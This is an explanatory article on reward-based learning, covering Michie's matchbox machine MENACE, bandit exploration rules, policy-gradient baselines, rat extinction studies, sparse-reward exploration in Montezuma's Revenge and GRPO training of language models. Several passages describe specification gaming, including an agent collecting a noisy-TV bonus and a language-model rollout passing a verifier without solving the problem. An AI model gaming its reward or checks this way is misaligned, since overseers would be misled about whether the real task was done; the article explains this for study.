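# Reward-based learning: how agents abandon failing actions, and how the stated objective decides what counts as winning

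## What does a reward-based learner do, and what is it told?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system tries something, receives a number that scores the result, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The main difference from supervised learning, in which a program trains on examples that include the right answer, is that nobody shows the system the correct move. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train board-game programs, robot controllers and, more recently, language models.

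The *agent* is the system that chooses actions and learns from the results. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing, usually a probability for each action in each situation. A *reward* is the number the agent receives after an action or at the end of a task. The *return* is the total reward over one *episode*, or run of the task, though some methods give later rewards less weight. *Exploration* means trying actions other than the one that currently looks best.

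Someone has to choose the numbers, though. The agent learns from the rewards, not from its designer's intentions, so it can earn them in a way the designer never wanted. To tell whether this happens because the agent failed at the real task and moved on to something else, we need to know how an agent drops an action that earns no reward, and what the rewards are actually given for. Both are easy to see in one of the earliest learning machines, which a person can work by hand.

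### A machine made of matchboxes

As the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *[FoR&AI] Machine Learning Explained*, tells the story, Donald Michie was a senior lecturer in surgical science at the University of Edinburgh in 1960 and had little claim to a computer, so he built his learning machine out of matchboxes. He called it MENACE, for Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine, and published a first account in 1961. Michie's *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, from 1963, gives a fuller description, including the rules and the reasons for them.

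MENACE plays noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) and always moves first. Each position it can face has its own matchbox, with the position drawn on the front. Michie counted 287 of these positions, treating rotations and reflections of a board as the same; later writers, including Brooks, count 304. Each box holds coloured beads, and each colour stands for a square where the machine could play. To choose a move, the operator finds the box for the current position, shakes it and tilts it forward. The beads run down to a V-shaped partition, and the colour of the first bead to reach it determines the move. After the opponent replies, the operator does the same with the box for the new position.

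The agent here is the boxes together with the fixed rules that the operator follows. An action is placing a nought on a particular square, and an episode is one game. The policy is the beads in the boxes. If three of the ten beads in a box are red, the machine plays the square that red stands for three times in ten. It needs no separate mechanism for exploration, since any colour still in the box can come up.

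MENACE learns after each game. If it won, the operator adds to every box used in that game three extra beads of the colour drawn from that box. If the game was a draw, the operator adds one extra bead to each box, and if MENACE lost, the operator removes the drawn bead from each. Only the final result is rewarded, so the reward and the return are the same number, which is +3 for a win, +1 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

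Boxes for earlier moves start with more beads. The box for the opening move holds four beads of each colour, boxes for MENACE's second move hold three, boxes for its third hold two, and boxes for its fourth hold one. (The fifth move needs no box, because only one square is left.) Michie chose these numbers because later moves probably contribute more to the outcome. The operator adds or removes the same number of beads whichever move the box is for, but one bead changes the odds far more in a box that holds three than in a box that holds twenty-one.

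In a losing game from Brooks, for example, MENACE opens in the middle of the top row and the opponent takes the top right corner. MENACE plays bottom middle, and the opponent takes the centre. MENACE blocks at bottom left, and the opponent answers at bottom right, which threatens two lines. MENACE blocks one of them at top left, and the opponent completes the other. If all four boxes were in their starting state, the loss changes them as follows.

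| MENACE's move | Beads per colour at the start | Beads in the box | Chance of this move before the loss | Chance after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: top middle | 4 | 12 | 33% | 27% |
| Second: bottom middle | 3 | 21 | 14% | 10% |
| Third: bottom left | 2 | 10 | 20% | 11% |
| Fourth: top left | 1 | 3 | 33% | 0% |

(The opening box has only twelve beads because symmetry leaves three different openings: corner, side and centre.)

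A single defeat has permanently removed the top-left move from the fourth box, which held one bead for each of the three empty squares. Bonus beads always match a bead the operator has just drawn, so no later success can bring that colour back. Two more defeats from the same position would empty the box. MENACE then resigns whenever it reaches that position, as Matthew Scroggs, who wrote a browser version, explains in *MENACE* (2015).

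MENACE's mistake was the second move, bottom middle, because it had no defence after the reply in the centre. By the time it chose top left, all three squares lost. Yet the chance of bottom middle fell only from 14% to 10%, while top left, which made no difference, received the heaviest penalty. Michie's rule about recent choices is a rule of thumb, and the machine relies on repetition to correct it. Bottom middle will keep losing against a competent opponent, and one of its beads will be removed each time.

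Martin Gardner (1962) assigned blame differently in the machine he designed for *How to build a game-learning machine and then teach it to play*. It has 24 boxes and plays hexapawn, a game with three chess pawns a side on a three-by-three board. After a loss, the operator removes only the bead for the machine's last move, and after a win the operator adds nothing. If the machine comes to an empty box, it resigns, and the operator removes the bead for its previous move. Over repeated losses, the removals go back one move at a time to a position where the machine still had a choice that did not lose. In the 50-game run that Gardner plotted, removing beads was enough for the machine to play perfectly after 36 games, 11 of which it lost.

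A machine that removes options for good can run out of moves if it faces a strong opponent while still playing more or less at random. Oliver Child, a student who built a copy of Michie's machine, trained a simulated version against a program that never loses. He reports in Chalkdust's *Menace* that boxes kept running out of beads, sometimes including the box for the empty board, which left the machine unable to start a game. He put more beads in that box, and learning slowed. Brooks avoided the problem in his own simulation by never taking the last bead from a box. Later systems mostly keep value estimates, which are numerical guesses at the return each action will bring, and adjust those instead of deleting actions.

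### The first tournament

MENACE's first opponent was Michie. By Gardner's account, they played 220 games over two days, and at first Michie won easily. After seventeen games the machine had given up every opening except the corner. (The magazine column has "17 moves"; the chapter reprinted as Gardner (1991), in *A Matchbox Game-Learning Machine*, has games, which makes more sense.) After the twentieth game it was drawing consistently. Michie then tried unsound variations, hoping to trap it, which worked until the machine learned to cope with them. He withdrew after losing eight games out of ten.

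The side and centre openings started with four beads each, so if "given up" means that the beads were gone, at least eight of the first seventeen games were defeats from those two openings. Neither opening is bad, since two perfect players will draw from any first square. MENACE dropped them because its later moves were still close to random, and a defeat caused by a later move also removed a bead from the opening.

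Michie's record is good evidence that the bead rule can produce steady draws within a few dozen games, but weak evidence for anything beyond that. It covers one run against one opponent, who changed his style partway through. His eight defeats in ten games at the end must owe something to his own play, because a perfect player cannot lose at noughts and crosses. Brooks suspects that Michie trained the machine with carefully chosen games and then played fairly randomly against it. Gardner's story of unsound variations would also account for the result. Brooks could not reproduce a machine that won most of its games, and he notes that other people's simulations have not done so either. In his runs, MENACE needed about 200 games against a perfect player to learn to draw every time, and it never won.

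### Who decided that a draw was good?

The rules of noughts and crosses rank a win above a draw and a draw above a loss, but they don't set how far apart the three are. Michie had to decide that. He writes that for this tournament he considered a draw "a good result" and a win an exceptionally good one, so he rewarded a draw with one bead and a win with three.

Under Michie's reward scheme, a line of play that always ends in a draw gains one bead per game. A riskier line that wins with probability *p* and otherwise loses gains an average of 3*p* − (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 1 beads per game. The two are equal when *p* is one half, so a line that wins four games in ten will tend to fall behind the safe one. If Michie had treated a draw as a defeat and taken a bead for it, the risky line would come out ahead at any *p* above zero.

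Against a perfect opponent, that harsher scheme would have left the machine unable to move. The machine could never win, so every game would remove a bead from the opening box, and the box would be empty after twelve games. Under the other scheme, the machine draws forever against the same opponent.

Michie thought the value of a draw should depend on the machine's past results. In a later computer version, each result was judged against a running average of earlier ones. He thought it obvious that a draw should be rewarded when the machine had usually been losing and punished when it had usually been winning. In the matchbox tournament, he plotted progress using the same values as the machine's rewards and punishments. His graph drops one level for a defeat, rises one for a draw and rises three for a win, and he judged the machine's skill by the slope. A different scale would have changed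 both how the machine learned and how its progress appeared on the graph.

MENACE receives only the beads. Brooks points out that it has no concept of three in a row, the goal of the game. The human player judges when the game is over and gives the operator one of three signals, for a loss, a draw or a win. If the player mixed up the signals for a win and a loss, MENACE would learn to lose by the same steps.

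### Specified and intended objectives

The psychologist Edward Thorndike (1911) called the principle behind all this the law of effect. In *Animal Intelligence*, he wrote that when satisfaction closely follows an animal's response to a situation, that response becomes more likely the next time the situation arises, and when discomfort follows, it becomes less likely. Michie openly borrowed terms from experimental psychology, and adding or confiscating a bead is about the simplest mechanical form of the law of effect.

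Thorndike also saw that what satisfies an animal need not be good for it. His examples for humans were excitement, overeating and alcohol. Under his law of effect, satisfaction strengthens the action it follows, whether or not that action is useful.

For artificial agents, the same gap lies between the *specified objective*, which is whatever earns reward under the rules of the task, and the *intended objective*, which is what the designer wanted done. Michie's specified objective was a bead count, earned in games against whoever was playing against his machine. His intended objective was presumably a machine that plays noughts and crosses well. The two nearly matched in his tournament, partly because he was a capable opponent who looked for weaknesses.

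Training against a weak opponent can earn MENACE many beads without teaching it to play well. Brooks trained a simulated MENACE for 4,000 games against a player that moved at random, and it then won 86% of its games against that player. Against a perfect player it lost 72%, hardly better than the 76% that an untrained machine lost, though this result varied a good deal from run to run. Child's machine, also trained against random play, sometimes made moves that looked irrational to him. The random player had often failed to block, so MENACE had won anyway and received three beads for each win.

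*Specification gaming* is scoring highly on the specified objective in a way the designer did not intend. MENACE trained on random play is a borderline case at best, since it won its games by legal moves and its weakness only appears when the opponent changes. For a clear case, suppose the operator added one bead for every nought placed in a game, whatever the result. A win on the third move would earn three beads, while passing it up and playing on would earn four or five, even if the machine then lost. Moves that prolonged the game would gain beads faster, so the machine would drift towards passing up wins, which would raise its score but make it a poor noughts-and-crosses player.

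A machine that keeps losing under Michie's original reward scheme is an ordinary failure, not a case of gaming, because it does badly on both the specified objective and the intended one. Gaming, which many writers call "reward hacking", requires a high score on the specified objective.

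## How does a learner come to abandon an action that does not pay?

A learner that keeps value estimates abandons an action when another has a higher estimate, rather than deleting it as MENACE does. Whether a reward of zero causes this switch depends on the action's estimate before the reward and on the estimates for the other actions.

The simplest setting for seeing how a learner abandons a failing action is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. The learner repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of actions ("arms") and receives the reward for each choice immediately. Unlike in noughts and crosses, a later mistake cannot spoil the result of an earlier choice.

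### Paying less than expected

A common rule for changing an estimate is:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α (r − Q(a))

Here Q(a) is the current estimate for action *a*, *r* is the reward just received for that action, and α is a step size between 0 and 1. The bracket holds the difference between the reward and the estimate. The estimate falls if the reward was lower than the estimate and rises if it was higher. With α = 0.5, the estimate moves halfway to the reward. The estimates for the other actions do not change.

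Suppose a learner has three actions. A and B always give a reward of 0, and C always gives a reward of 1. The learner is *greedy*, meaning it always takes the action with the highest estimated reward, and it breaks ties by choosing the earlier letter. All three estimates start at 4, far above any actual reward.

| Choice | Action | Reward | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
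| 1 | A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | B | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | C | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 4 | C | 1 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| 5 | A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | C | 1 | 1.75 | 1.375 |
| 8 | C | 1 | 1.375 | 1.1875 |

From the seventh choice on, the learner stays with C, because its estimate for C approaches 1 from above while its estimates for A and B stay at exactly 1. Earlier, after the fourth choice, the learner had dropped C for a while, although C had given a reward every time. Each reward was only 1, when the estimate for C was 4 and then 2.5, so the estimate fell below those for A and B.

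If all the estimates start at 0 instead, the learner takes A, receives 0, and computes 0 + 0.5 × (0 − 0) = 0. The estimates are still tied, so the learner chooses A again and repeats it forever without trying C. If the estimates start at −1, a reward of 0 raises A's estimate to −0.5, above the other two, so the learner stays with A.

If something made the learner that started from 0 try C just once, its estimate for C would rise to 0.5 and it would abandon A for good, even though its estimate for A had not changed. A learner can therefore abandon an action that has done exactly as well as expected if it finds a better one.

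### Four ways of trying something else

The plainest way to make a learner come across something better is to have it act at random now and then. This rule, *epsilon-greedy*, uses a small probability ε:

- with probability 1 − ε, take the action with the highest Q(a)
- with probability ε, pick one of the *k* actions at random, each with chance 1/*k*

With ε = 0.1 and three actions, the learner stuck on A picks C at random about once in 30 choices. The first time it does so, C gets the highest estimate and becomes its usual choice. However, the random picks don't depend on the estimates, so the learner still chooses A or B about once in fifteen choices, however often they have produced no reward. Engineers often reduce ε as training goes on.

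*Optimistic starting values* need no randomness. The designer sets every initial Q(a) above the highest possible reward, as in the table, and a greedy learner then works through the actions because each one's reward falls short of its estimate. The effect wears off, so if B began to give a reward of 5 after the learner had settled on C, the learner would never find out. The effect also depends on the step size. If the estimate is a plain average of past rewards, the first reward replaces the starting value entirely, and optimism prompts only one try of each action.

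An *upper confidence bound* rule, or UCB, adds a bonus for actions that the learner has seldom tried. After trying each action once, it takes the action with the highest value of:

Q(a) + c √(ln t / N(a))

In this formula, *t* is the number of the current choice, N(a) is how often the learner has taken *a* so far, Q(a) is the average reward from *a*, and *c* sets the weight of the bonus. Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Paul Fischer published the best-known version in 2002. Taking an action shrinks its bonus while the bonuses of the others rise slowly, so the learner leaves an action when its average reward no longer makes up for the lost bonus. In the three-action example with *c* = 1, the learner tries A on its first choice and settles on C from the fourth. It goes back to A on its 11th, 37th and 94th choices, and keeps returning at ever longer intervals.

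*Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, keeps a whole probability distribution for each action instead of a single estimate. For rewards that are either 0 or 1, the learner draws a number for each action and takes the action with the highest draw:

x(a) ~ Beta(1 + successes of a, 1 + failures of a)

The Beta distribution describes how likely each possible value of the action's success rate is. For an untried action it is flat between 0 and 1, and each zero reward shifts it downwards. After *n* zeros from A, the draw for A exceeds the draw for an untried action with probability 1/(*n* + 2), which is one in three after a single zero and one in ten after eight. Zeros count against A because the flat starting distribution has an average of one half, so A is again doing worse than expected. If the starting distribution were concentrated near 0, the learner would leave A much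 more slowly.

### Quitting too early

In the examples so far, each action always gave the same reward. When rewards vary, a learner can abandon the best action because of a bad start. Suppose A gives 0.4 every time, and B gives 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. B is better, with an average of 0.5. A greedy learner tries each action once, then always picks the one with the higher average reward so far. In half of all runs, B gives 0 on that first try. The learner then picks A every time, because A's average stays at 0.4 and B's stays at 0 unless B is tried again.

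The learner can also abandon B in the other half of the runs. If B gives a reward of 1 and then 0 twice, its average falls to one third, and the learner leaves. Counting all the ways B's average can later fall below 0.4, we find that the greedy learner ends up on A in about three runs out of four. With a fixed step size of 0.5 and estimates that start from 0, it ends up on A in every run, because three zeros in a row put B behind A whatever B's earlier rewards were, and three zeros in a row are bound to occur eventually.

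The same thing happens in less contrived problems. On a standard set of 2,000 randomly generated ten-armed bandits with noisy rewards, a greedy learner found the best arm in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, its first tries of the best arm had given low rewards, and it never tried that arm again.

Trying B more often would prevent the error, but every try of A spent on the comparison costs something too. The usual measure of both costs is *regret*. *Differentiable Bandit Exploration* (2020) writes it as the gap between the best arm's reward and the chosen arm's, summed over all choices. In terms of average rewards, with μ* for the best action and μ(aₜ) for the action taken at choice *t*, the expected regret over *T* choices is the average of:

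(μ* − μ(a₁)) + (μ* − μ(a₂)) + … + (μ* − μ(a_T))

In this example, each choice of A adds 0.1 to the regret. A learner that tries each action once and then commits to whichever did better has an expected regret of about 500 over 10,000 choices, nearly all of it from the runs in which it commits to A. If it tries each action 100 times before committing, the trials of A add 10 to the regret, but the average for B falls below 0.4 in only about 2% of runs, and the expected regret is just under 30.

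The extra trials gain nothing over a short run. With ten choices, trying each action five times gives an expected regret of 0.5, the same as committing after one try each. So quitting after a single failure can be reasonable when little time is left. But the learner does not know how much better one action is than the other, and often does not know how many choices remain.

Epsilon-greedy with a fixed ε of 0.1 will eventually rank B above A, but it keeps taking A one time in twenty. This adds about 50 to the regret every 10,000 choices, indefinitely. Researchers look for *sublinear* regret, which grows more slowly than the number of choices, so that the average loss per choice goes to zero. If *c* is large enough, UCB achieves this, with regret that grows in proportion to the logarithm of *T*. This is possible only because UCB takes the worse action less and less often.

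### Changing the policy directly

The rules above choose actions by comparing numbers attached to them. *Policy-gradient* methods adjust the probabilities of the actions directly, and they matter a good deal at present. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, find that two methods of this family, PPO and GRPO, dominate the reinforcement learning of large language models. The basic update is:

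θ ← θ + α (r − b) ∇ log π(a)

Here π is the policy, and θ stands for the adjustable numbers that determine its probabilities. The gradient ∇ log π(a) is the direction of change in θ that makes the action just taken more probable. The *baseline* *b* is a number that the designer sets or the algorithm computes without regard to the action taken. The update makes the action more likely when *r* is above *b* and less likely when *r* is below *b*, in which case the other actions gain the probability it loses.

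A zero reward therefore has no fixed meaning. Take the three actions again, each with a probability of one third, and let θ hold one preference score per action, which the policy turns into probabilities with the softmax function (it exponentiates each score and divides by the total). The learner takes A and receives 0. With α = 0.5, this is what happens to A:

| Baseline | r − b | Probability of A afterwards |
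|---|---|---|
| −1/3 | +1/3 | 37% |
| 0 | 0 | 33% |
| 1/3 | −1/3 | 30% |

With a baseline of 0, a reward of 0 changes nothing. The learner will still leave A eventually, because each time it takes C, the reward of 1 raises the probability of C and lowers the probabilities of the other two actions. With a baseline of one third, the current average reward, a reward of 0 also lowers the probability of A. The running average in Michie's later computer version was such a baseline. In REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, *r* is the return of the whole episode. Actor-critic methods, as Yang and colleagues explain, learn a value estimate for each situation and use it as the baseline, so an action becomes more probable only if it does better than the policy usually does from that situation.

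The baseline does not change the average update. Because the probabilities always add up to one, the average of ∇ log π(a) over the learner's own choices is zero, and multiplying it by *b* still gives zero. In the example, the average change in the score of A is −0.056 with any baseline. With *b* = 0, all of that change comes from when the learner takes C.

For this reason, textbooks long presented the baseline as a way to reduce noise in the updates. But a learner updates from one sample at a time, not from the average, and each sample changes which actions it will sample next. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) separated this effect from noise in *Beyond variance reduction*. They ran a learner on three arms that paid 1, 0.7 and 0, starting from a policy that gave the best arm a probability of less than 1%. They compared two equally noisy baselines, one half a unit above the least noisy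 baseline and the other half a unit below it. With the higher baseline, all fifteen runs reached the best arm. With the lower one, the policies settled quickly, some of them on the arm that paid 0.7.

Chung and colleagues call the second pattern *committal* behaviour. With a low baseline, *r* − *b* is positive for almost any reward, so the learner becomes more likely to repeat whatever it has just done. Their simplest case has two arms, with rewards of 1 and 0, and a baseline of −1. Choosing the arm with reward 0 then gives an update of 0 − (−1) = 1, which makes the learner more likely to choose that arm again. In 100 runs of 200 steps for each of three step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs got stuck on that arm, with the most at the largest step size. Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 would have prevented this, since both possible updates would then favour the better arm.

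The same problem can arise without a baseline of −1, because only the difference *r* − *b* enters the update. Arms with rewards of 2 and 1 and no baseline give exactly the same learner, so a designer could create the problem by giving a point for every attempt. These experiments used the *natural* policy gradient, a variant that takes much larger steps after improbable actions, but Chung and colleagues prove a convergence result for the ordinary version on the same two arms.

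*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) uses an exact measure of how readily an algorithm commits to one action. If the learner draws the same action every time, the combined probability of all the other actions shrinks. The *committal rate* is, roughly, the largest power κ for which that probability shrinks at least as fast as 1/*t*^κ after *t* draws. If κ is greater than 1, the chances of drawing another action add up to a finite number over all future draws, so the learner may never try another action again. Earlier studies had suggested that a baseline helps more by curbing this commitment than by reducing noise.

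### When reward stops for an animal

Psychologists call the withdrawal of reward *extinction*. During extinction, the animal responds less and less, and for a while its responses also vary more. Stahlman, Roberts and Blaisdell (2010) describe this increase as the best-established generalization about variation in behaviour, with evidence from pigeons, rats and humans.

Benavides, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats*, gave six rats a row of five levers. For 15 sessions, pressing the middle lever produced condensed milk at irregular intervals averaging 20 seconds, and the other levers produced nothing. Then the milk stopped. Within six sessions, rates of 3 to 20 presses a minute on the middle lever fell below 0.5 for most of the rats. The researchers also measured how widely each rat spread its presses, in bits, where 0 means all presses are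 on one lever and about 2.3 means they are even across all five. The spread rose in every rat, from between 0.1 and 1.3 during training to between 1.1 and 2 afterwards, though the middle lever remained the most used. In a second experiment, in which every lever could produce milk, the spread rose again in all six rats.

Other kinds of response show the same pattern. Mice in *Elevated dopamine alters consummatory pattern generation and increases behavioral variability during learning* licked less when their sucrose stopped, and the length of their licks varied more. In *Response‐force changes early in extinction with and without a changing force criterion*, a response had to fall within a set range of force, and its force varied more as the response died out.

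The cause of this spread is hard to isolate, so it may not be exploration. Stahlman and colleagues point out that training and extinction differ in several ways, including the expectation of reward, the density of reward and the overall rate of responding. In the lever experiments, the rats also moved to a chamber with a different smell and different lights when the milk stopped, so the new surroundings may account for some of the spread.

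The learning rules in this section need additions to reproduce the pattern. Suppose a greedy learner has an estimate of 1 for the middle lever and 0 for the other four, which have never paid. When the reward stops, its estimate for the middle lever falls to 0.5, then 0.25, but stays above 0, so the learner keeps pressing that lever forever. An epsilon-greedy learner would sometimes press the other levers, but no more often than before the reward stopped. Neither learner would press less often, because a bandit algorithm has to take some action at every step, while a rat can do something other than press. To get a learner that stops, the designer would have to add resting as an action and subtract a small penalty for each press, so that the estimate for pressing could fall below the estimate for resting.

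The update rule also differs from animals in what remains after extinction. It overwrites its estimate, so a learner whose estimate has gone from 1 to nearly 0 holds no record of the 1. Classical error-correction models of animal learning likewise treat extinction as unlearning. According to *The computational nature of memory modification*, researchers widely accept that this is wrong. An extinguished response can return after time passes, after the animal gets the reward for free again, or when the animal goes back to the place where it first learned. *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* notes that studies have found the last of these effects, *renewal*, in humans, rodents and pigeons. Renewal also matters clinically. Anselme and Güntürkün (2026) give a relapse rate of roughly 19% to 62% among patients who first benefited from exposure therapy for fear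 and later met the feared situation again.

Benavides and colleagues tested for renewal by returning their rats to the original chamber, still without milk. In the first experiment, five of the six pressed the middle lever more in the first session back than in the last session of extinction, though at no more than a quarter of their training rate. With so few animals, the increase was statistically significant only over two sessions combined. A learner with a single estimate for the lever would show no such increase, while one with a separate estimate for each chamber would start pressing as if the milk had never stopped, because extinction in the second chamber would not have changed its estimate for the first. The rats' behaviour fell between the two, which suggests that they kept the old learning but also carried over some of what they learned in the second chamber.

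## What happens when nothing the learner tries pays?

Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options at each, and gives a reward of 1 if all 20 choices are right and 0 otherwise. An agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability 1/2²⁰, or about once in a million attempts. With ten more steps, it would succeed about once in a billion. A reward is *sparse* when it arrives this rarely, typically only when the whole task succeeds.

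Before the first success, the learner has nothing to reinforce. As in the bandit examples, value estimates that start at 0 stay there, and a policy-gradient learner with a running average as its baseline still has its original policy after 100,000 failures. Optimistic starting values would stop a value-based learner from repeating failed attempts, but that helps little if it gets no feedback until the end of each attempt. Even a learner that never tries the same sequence twice needs about half a million attempts on average to succeed.

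The task becomes far easier if a wrong choice ends the attempt at once. Every failure still gets a reward of 0, but if an attempt ends at step 12, the learner can tell that the first eleven choices were right. A learner that remembers this needs at most 21 attempts. The classical remedies for sparse reward rely on this kind of information, which the agent can observe but the reward doesn't reflect.

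### Bonuses for new places

The 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge became the standard test of these remedies. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists what the player must do to earn the first points: climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, take another ladder down, walk left, jump clear of an enemy, climb a third ladder and pick up a key. All this happens in the first of 24 rooms. DQN, an early program that learned Atari games from the screen image, explored with epsilon-greedy. It still scored 0 after 200 million frames, more than five weeks of continuous play.

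One remedy is an *exploration bonus*, which gives the agent something extra for reaching a state (a situation in the game) that it has seldom visited. A typical version replaces the reward *r* with:

r + β / √N(s)

N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state *s*, and β sets the weight of the bonus. The UCB rule for bandits also favours actions the learner has seldom tried, but it uses its bonus only to choose the next action. Here the bonus is part of the reward, so the agent also learns which earlier actions lead to new states.

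*RLeXplore* (2024) notes that counting visits works nearly optimally when there are few states but scales badly to complex ones. In a video game, almost every screen differs from all earlier screens in some detail, so nearly every count would be zero. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) therefore proposed a *pseudo-count*. A model assigns each screen a probability, based on the screens it has seen so far. If ψ is the probability of a screen before the model trains on it once more, and ψ′ the probability afterwards, the pseudo-count, in the form that *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives, is:

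N̂(s) = ψ (1 − ψ′) / (ψ′ − ψ)

If seeing a screen once more raises its probability from 1% to 2%, the pseudo-count is 0.98, so the screen counts as seen about once. If the probability rises only to 1.1%, the pseudo-count is 9.9. A screen that resembles many earlier ones can get a high pseudo-count even if that exact image has never appeared. With this bonus, DQN's score on Montezuma's Revenge rose from 0 to 3,705, according to the comparison in *Go-Explore* (2019).

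Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, found a simpler way to measure novelty, using two neural networks. The first has random weights that never change, and it turns each screen into a list of meaningless numbers. The second learns to predict those numbers from the screens the agent sees. Its error is small on screens like those it has trained on and large on unfamiliar ones, so the error can serve as the bonus. An agent using this method scored about 8,000 points at Montezuma's Revenge, where the average human player scores fewer than 5,000, and it occasionally completed the first level. Earlier programs had needed human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state to do as well.

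### Returning before exploring

An agent that has once reached a distant room must find its way back before it can explore further, and random actions on the way can kill it. *Go-Explore* separates returning from exploring. The program keeps an archive of the different situations it has reached, each with a saved copy of the game, and repeats four steps:

- pick a situation from the archive, favouring those it has seldom picked
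- restore the saved game
- take random actions from there
- add any new situations to the archive, and replace an old entry if the new route to it is better

A second phase then trains a policy to follow the best routes reliably when the game includes some randomness.

In the 20-step task, if a wrong choice ends the attempt but the agent can save its position after each right one, it needs an average of two tries per step, or only about 40 in all. This holds even if it chooses at random and remembers none of its mistakes.

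Go-Explore averaged 43,763 points on Montezuma's Revenge, or 666,474 when the researchers supplied some knowledge of the game, and its best score was 18,003,200. *First return, then explore* (2020) gives the human record as 1.2 million. The comparison with earlier programs is not quite fair, because Go-Explore trained partly in a version of the game without randomness, while many of the others faced randomness throughout. Go-Explore also restored saved states, which few tasks outside a computer allow.

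The 2020 work also tested a version that returned to the chosen situation by playing. Losing a life did not lower the score, so this agent learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance sooner. As a result, it often reached the treasure room with no lives left, and a bug in the software prevents a player on the last life from reaching the next level. The researchers therefore ended each episode at the first death.

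### The noisy television

Suppose a maze contains a television that shows random images, and the agent's bonus is its error in predicting what it will see next. The agent can never learn to predict the next image, so it keeps earning a bonus for as long as it watches. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this *noisy-TV problem* to 1991, when Jürgen Schmidhuber first used prediction error as a reward.

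*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested the thought experiment by adding a television to a maze and giving the agents an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although in very long runs the agents sometimes came to reach the maze's reward consistently. According to the same study, a weak learning algorithm or a partial view of the surroundings can also make an orderly process look as unpredictable as a random one.

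Random network distillation should resist the simplest television, because repeated images soon become familiar. But a television that never repeats keeps showing new images. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested this in a three-dimensional maze where the agent carried the television and could watch it at any time. Watching television produced the highest bonus of any situation measured. Of the agents with a bonus, only one, which used a modified version of the method, did better than an agent without one, and only slightly (0.9 to 0.85).

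The agent in front of the television is not making a mistake, given its rewards. If the exit is worth 1 and takes 100 steps to reach, while watching earns a bonus of 0.05 a step, then 100 steps of watching earn 5. The designer meant the bonus only as a way of finding the exit, but the learning rule adds it to the reward and cannot tell the two apart. An exploration bonus is therefore part of the specified objective, and an agent that collects it indefinitely is gaming that objective. (Rewards for progress towards the goal, another common remedy, carry a similar risk.)

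Count-based bonuses limit this problem if the program can recognise repeated states, because the bonus for a state shrinks with each visit. Schmidhuber instead rewarded the *fall* in prediction error, so an error that drops from 0.8 to 0.6 earns 0.2, and one that stays at 0.8 earns nothing. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) develops a method on the same principle, but describes robust exploration around such distractions as an open problem.

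### When every rollout fails

Reward is sparse when language models train on difficult mathematics or programming problems. A *verifier*, usually a program that checks the final answer or runs the code, gives each *rollout* (one complete attempt by the current policy) a reward of 1 or 0. A solution that goes wrong in its last line therefore gets the same 0 as one that goes wrong in its first line.

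GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, samples a group of G rollouts for the same problem and compares each reward with the group's average:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_G) / G

The result is the rollout's *advantage*. It takes the place of *r* − *b* in the policy-gradient update, and every token (a word or piece of a word) in the rollout gets the same advantage. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive this as REINFORCE with the group's average as the baseline. Many versions also divide by the spread of rewards in the group. For a group of eight without that division, the advantages are:

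| Correct rollouts | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

When all eight rollouts fail, the baseline is 0 and so is every advantage. The problem then contributes nothing to the update, so the wrong answers do not become less likely. If only one rollout succeeds, it gets a large positive advantage, and GRPO gives the same advantage to a rollout that passes the verifier without solving the problem.

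If the model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, the chance that at least one of eight rollouts succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7%. The other 92.3% of groups provide no learning signal, so it takes 13 groups on average to get a useful one. Sixteen rollouts would raise the chance to only 14.9%. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance with eight rollouts is 0.8%.

Such groups appear to be common. In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter language model on 200 short Python programming tasks from MBPP, with four rollouts per group. Every advantage was zero in 74% of groups, and 83% of all responses earned no reward. The model trained for about 600 steps with practically no reward before it began to learn.

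The 74% also includes groups in which all four rollouts succeeded. But only 17% of responses were correct, and some of those were in mixed groups, so at least 60% of groups must have failed completely. If every rollout had had the same 17% chance of success, fewer than half of the groups would have failed completely. The failures were therefore concentrated on certain problems or stretches of training.

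This was a very small model, but larger ones have the same difficulty. *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 35% of problems gave no signal in runs with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. It also compares two variants of GRPO at successive points in training, and finds a strong correlation (−0.86) between the share of problems on which every rollout failed and relative test performance. But a weaker model will both fail more problems and do worse on tests, so the correlation cannot show how much of the poor performance comes from the missing updates.

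One remedy gives failed problems extra rollouts, two at a time, until one succeeds or the budget runs out. For problems that still fail, it replaces the group's average with an estimate that is never exactly 0. After eight failures the estimate is (0 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.1, so each failed rollout scores below it. The model then becomes less likely to repeat those answers, though the update doesn't direct it towards a correct one.

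### Standard incentives on hard problems

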